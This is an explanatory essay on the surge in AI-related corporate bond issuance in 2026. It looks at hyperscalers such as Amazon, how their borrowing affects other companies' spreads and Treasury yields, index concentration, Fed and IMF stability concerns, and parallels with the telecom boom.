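EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counts private securities that large institutions can trade among themselves but not those that companies place directly with a few investors. The $599 billion estimate is lower than the Fed's figure even though it includes private debt and extends a month later, so the Fed must be counting borrowers or purposes that the estimate leaves out. Comparing Bank of America's July figure with the Fed's October one would wrongly suggest that borrowing had more than doubled in three months.

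The week before Amazon's sale, JPMorgan forecast that US companies would sell a record $1.81 trillion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, reports that the market strategist Ed Yardeni put sales at about $1.7 trillion by the end of July and expected them to pass $2 trillion for the first time. Vanguard's figures imply a smaller total of about $1.2 trillion by July, since $132 billion was 11% of supply, but that pace also leads to about $2 trillion for the year. JPMorgan was right to expect a record, but its forecast was probably about a tenth too low.

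These totals include bonds that replace old ones, which require no new money from investors. Net issuance, which subtracts repayments, is a better measure of the strain on lenders. In June 2026, *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) put net issuance for the year so far at $140 billion for AI-related investment-grade bonds and $146 billion for all others. AI thus accounted for almost half of net issuance, although the Fed put its share of gross issuance by nonfinancial companies at about 31%.

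### What other companies pay

A large bond sale can raise borrowing costs for similar companies even if nothing about them has changed. Suppose an insurer owns an Alphabet bond with a spread of 70 basis points and considers Amazon equally safe. If Amazon offers a new bond at 80, the insurer can sell the Alphabet bond and buy Amazon's. When enough investors do this, the price of Alphabet's bond falls and its spread rises toward 80. Alphabet pays nothing extra on the old bond, but it must offer about 80 on its next one.

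The same thing can happen to a railroad or a drug company, but more weakly. Investors do not see these companies' bonds as close substitutes for Amazon's, and many funds hold them to avoid depending too much on technology.

On 7 July 2026, the day Amazon sold $25 billion of notes, spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points, according to Bank of America. A rise of 10 basis points in a ten-year bond's yield lowers its price by roughly 0.8%. The ten-year Treasury yield also rose by 8 basis points that day.

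One day's prices cannot prove that Amazon caused either change. Oil prices, war news or inflation forecasts might have raised Treasury yields even without the sale. Spreads could also have widened because investors took the surprise sale as a sign that hyperscalers would spend more than expected, rather than because there were too many bonds to buy. Bank of America drew attention to this sale because it went badly, so it may not be typical. A better test would compare many days with large sales to similar days without them, and check whether prices recovered within a week.

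A longer comparison suggests that the effect on other companies has been small. The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes corporate bond spreads as roughly unchanged since the previous November. The next edition, six months later, again found little change in investment-grade spreads, according to 樊志菁 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. Amazon's own ten-year spread rose from 55 to 80 basis points between November 2025 and July 2026. If AI borrowing were crowding out highly rated companies in general, the average investment-grade spread should have widened too. However, other companies' spreads might have narrowed if the hyperscalers had borrowed less.

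Weaker borrowers may be more exposed. Spreads on high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies rated below investment grade, rose slightly between May and November. In Europe, where the bond market is smaller and the hyperscalers are newer to it, the fund manager Carlo De Luca told Morningstar that further waves of their bonds could crowd out local companies.

### What governments pay

Corporate bonds also compete with government debt. If a pension fund puts $1 billion into Amazon's 30-year notes, it cannot put that money into Treasuries. The US government still has to borrow, so it must offer a yield high enough to attract another buyer.

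Yardeni thinks this is the main way the bond market has adjusted. In his view, investors wanted AI-related bonds so much that spreads barely widened, and Treasury yields rose instead. In September 2026, JPMorgan found that AI companies' debt equaled 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing that year (reported in Tiarsmith, 2026, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*).

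Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest they pay. If he is right, higher yields will do little to discourage them, and homebuyers and less profitable companies will have to cut back instead. He probably exaggerates, since Amazon borrowed in five currencies partly to avoid paying a higher spread on all its dollar bonds. But a company that hopes to earn 20% on a data center is unlikely to cancel it because its interest rate has risen by half a percentage point.

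Inflation and government deficits also push up Treasury yields. Slok attributes higher short-term yields mainly to inflation, which keeps the Fed from cutting rates, and higher 20- to 30-year yields to worries about the deficit. He thinks the hyperscalers' borrowing mostly affects yields at maturities of two to seven years.

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Treasury yields used to price Amazon's notes rose by about 60 basis points at three years, 40 at ten and 30 at forty. As a rough test, long-term yields should have risen most if heavy issuance of long corporate bonds had been the main cause. Inflation and central bank policy fit the pattern better, though AI debt could still have had a smaller effect.

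Even a rise in Treasury yields as small as July's 8 basis points would cost the government $1.6 billion a year if it lasted and applied to $2 trillion of new debt, about one year's deficit. Mortgage rates tend to follow Treasury yields, and the same rise would add about $320 to the first year's interest on a $400,000 mortgage.

### Why index funds end up with more technology debt

A corporate bond index gives the most weight to the companies with the most debt, whereas a stock index usually gives the most weight to those with the highest market value. When Amazon sells $25 billion of bonds that qualify for a bond index, its weight in that index rises, and funds that track the index must buy more of its debt. Other fund managers often buy too, because clients compare their results with the index.

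The change is clearest in small markets. Amazon sold its first Swiss franc bonds in May 2026, and by summer it and Alphabet made up about 3.5% of the Swiss corporate index. In Morningstar's index of eurozone corporate bonds, the technology sector's share rose from 3.97% at the end of 2025 to 4.82%.

These shares are still modest. If the two companies' franc bonds lost a tenth of their value, the Swiss index would fall by only 0.35%. The bigger concern is that many savers already depend on AI through their stocks. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them tied to AI, make up more than 40% of the index. People hold bonds partly to soften losses on stocks, but an Amazon bond may do that less well if investors lose faith in AI and sell both.

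### What central banks fear

Fed officials became more concerned over the year. In November 2025, the month of Amazon's sale, Fed governor Philip Jefferson said more debt could increase losses if sentiment toward AI changed, and promised to watch it closely, according to Treasury Today. In February 2026 Fed staff were still more worried about stock prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). In May the Fed called the credit quality of investment-grade companies robust. By November it had added a section on borrowing for data centers to its stability report.

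The Fed looked beyond ordinary debt at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*). Amazon had $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025, which would be a little under a tenth of the lease total. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

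Adding these figures together overstates what the companies will pay. A guarantee costs nothing if the building keeps its value. Rent due in 2040 is also a smaller burden than the same sum due today, and the Fed did not adjust for this. The Bank of England nevertheless reached a similar total, just over $4 trillion, for the hyperscalers' debt and possible obligations.

The Fed is concerned about how losses could spread. A developer with weak finances can borrow more easily if a hyperscaler has agreed to rent the finished building. If demand for AI falls and the hyperscaler leaves when its lease ends, the developer may be unable to repay. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of such debt. Under a guarantee like the one Meta gave for Hyperion, the hyperscaler would bear some of the loss just as its own sales were falling. Chipmakers that guarantee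 the resale value of their chips face a similar risk.

The largest US bank groups also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private lenders and utilities connected to AI. The Fed still judged the banking system sound, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Barr worried that "it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors cannot tell which fund will lose money, they may sell all of them. The Bank of England gave a similar warning about joint ventures and companies that invest in their own customers.

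In the Fed's survey of market contacts, the share naming AI as a major risk rose from 50% in spring (10 of 20 people) to 87% in autumn (20 of 23). The rise is less alarming than it sounds because the samples were small and some respondents were thinking of stock prices or cyberattacks rather than debt.

In a June speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), the International Monetary Fund's markets director, Tobias Adrian, said large technology companies were financing about half of their AI infrastructure in credit markets, using medium- or long-term debt for equipment that may soon be obsolete. Amazon fits that description, since its net long-term borrowing in the year to June 2026 equaled about 45% of its net spending on property and equipment. Adrian thought the mismatch between the debt's term and the equipment's useful life was manageable while customers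 kept paying, but warned that competition, including from free open models, could hurt profits by making it harder to charge for AI.

Adrian also warned that investors, as well as companies, were using borrowed money, according to ChannelNews. A hedge fund might buy $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own cash and borrowed money for the rest. If the bonds fell by 5%, it would lose half of that cash, and its lenders might force it to sell, pushing prices down further. The Fed found in November that hedge fund borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013.

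### The case for calm

The companies that have borrowed the most also earn the most. Amazon's operating income is more than twelve times its likely interest bill, and the other large hyperscalers except Oracle have similarly strong finances. American companies and households did not look overstretched either. In May the Fed reported that their combined debt was at its lowest relative to the economy since the early 2000s. The investment-grade bond market grew only 2.9% in 2025, against a long-run average of 7.8% a year, which may help explain how it absorbed so much new debt in 2026.

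Slok adds that pension funds and insurers are providing much of the money. A bank that funds long loans with deposits can collapse if its customers all withdraw their money at once, but an insurer that owes pensions in 2060 can keep an Amazon bond through a slump and wait for repayment. Slok cites research by the economist Coppola, who found that insurers steadied bond prices in downturns because they had less need to sell.

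This is a good reason to expect a slower crisis than a bank run, but Slok works for Apollo, an investment firm that arranges private loans, and his account is too reassuring in places. The $1 trillion of bank exposure shows that banks are involved in AI too. The largest US life insurers had unusually high leverage in 2026, and some private credit funds had to limit withdrawals that spring. Patient investors can also make losses larger by lending long after nervous ones would have stopped.

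### Is this the telecom boom again?

The Fed compared data center construction with the broadband boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the boom. During that boom, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic they expected. Equipment makers lent money to their own customers, much as Amazon and Nvidia now invest in AI companies that buy their computing or chips. When traffic grew more slowly than expected, prices collapsed and many telephone and internet companies failed.

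Most of the companies that failed had little other income, whereas Amazon could pay its lenders from retail and advertising. The Fed noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need for debt until 2026. Much of the fiber also lay unused, but so far Amazon's customers have taken new capacity almost as soon as it was ready.

High credit ratings offer less reassurance, because they depend on reported earnings. The phone company WorldCom had an investment-grade rating when it sold almost $12 billion of bonds in May 2001. It went bankrupt fourteen months later, after overstating its profits. Nobody has shown similar misreporting at Amazon.

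The comparison is least favorable to AI in what would remain after a crash. Fiber lasts for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry growing internet traffic. An AI data center's buildings and power connections would also survive, but most of the money goes on chips that may not last.

### If lenders stopped buying

A short interruption in the bond market would hardly matter to Amazon, which had enough cash and securities in mid-2026 to wait months before borrowing again. The one-day closure of the US bond market in March 2026 did not stop it from borrowing a record amount.

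Higher interest rates alone would not stop it either. An extra percentage point on $100 billion of new debt would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its operating income.

A year without access to lenders would be more serious. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow covered only about four fifths of its net purchases of property and equipment. Without borrowing or drawing on its savings, it would have had to cut those purchases by about a fifth and stop buying stakes in other companies. It would still have spent about 30% more on property and equipment than in 2025, so losing access to the bond market would slow the growth in construction, but construction would continue.

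Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to raise their capital expenditure from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.08 trillion in 2027. Without new debt, they could afford that increase only if their cash flow grew very quickly. Payments under contracts they had already signed would also leave less for new projects.

Developers would run out of money much sooner, because they have no online store or advertising business to bring in cash. A hyperscaler that needed a half-finished building might take it over, but it would have to delay one of its own. AI companies that depend on raising money might cut their orders at the same time, so even Amazon could decide to build less than it could afford. The industry would probably build fewer data centers, and the richest companies would own a larger share of them.
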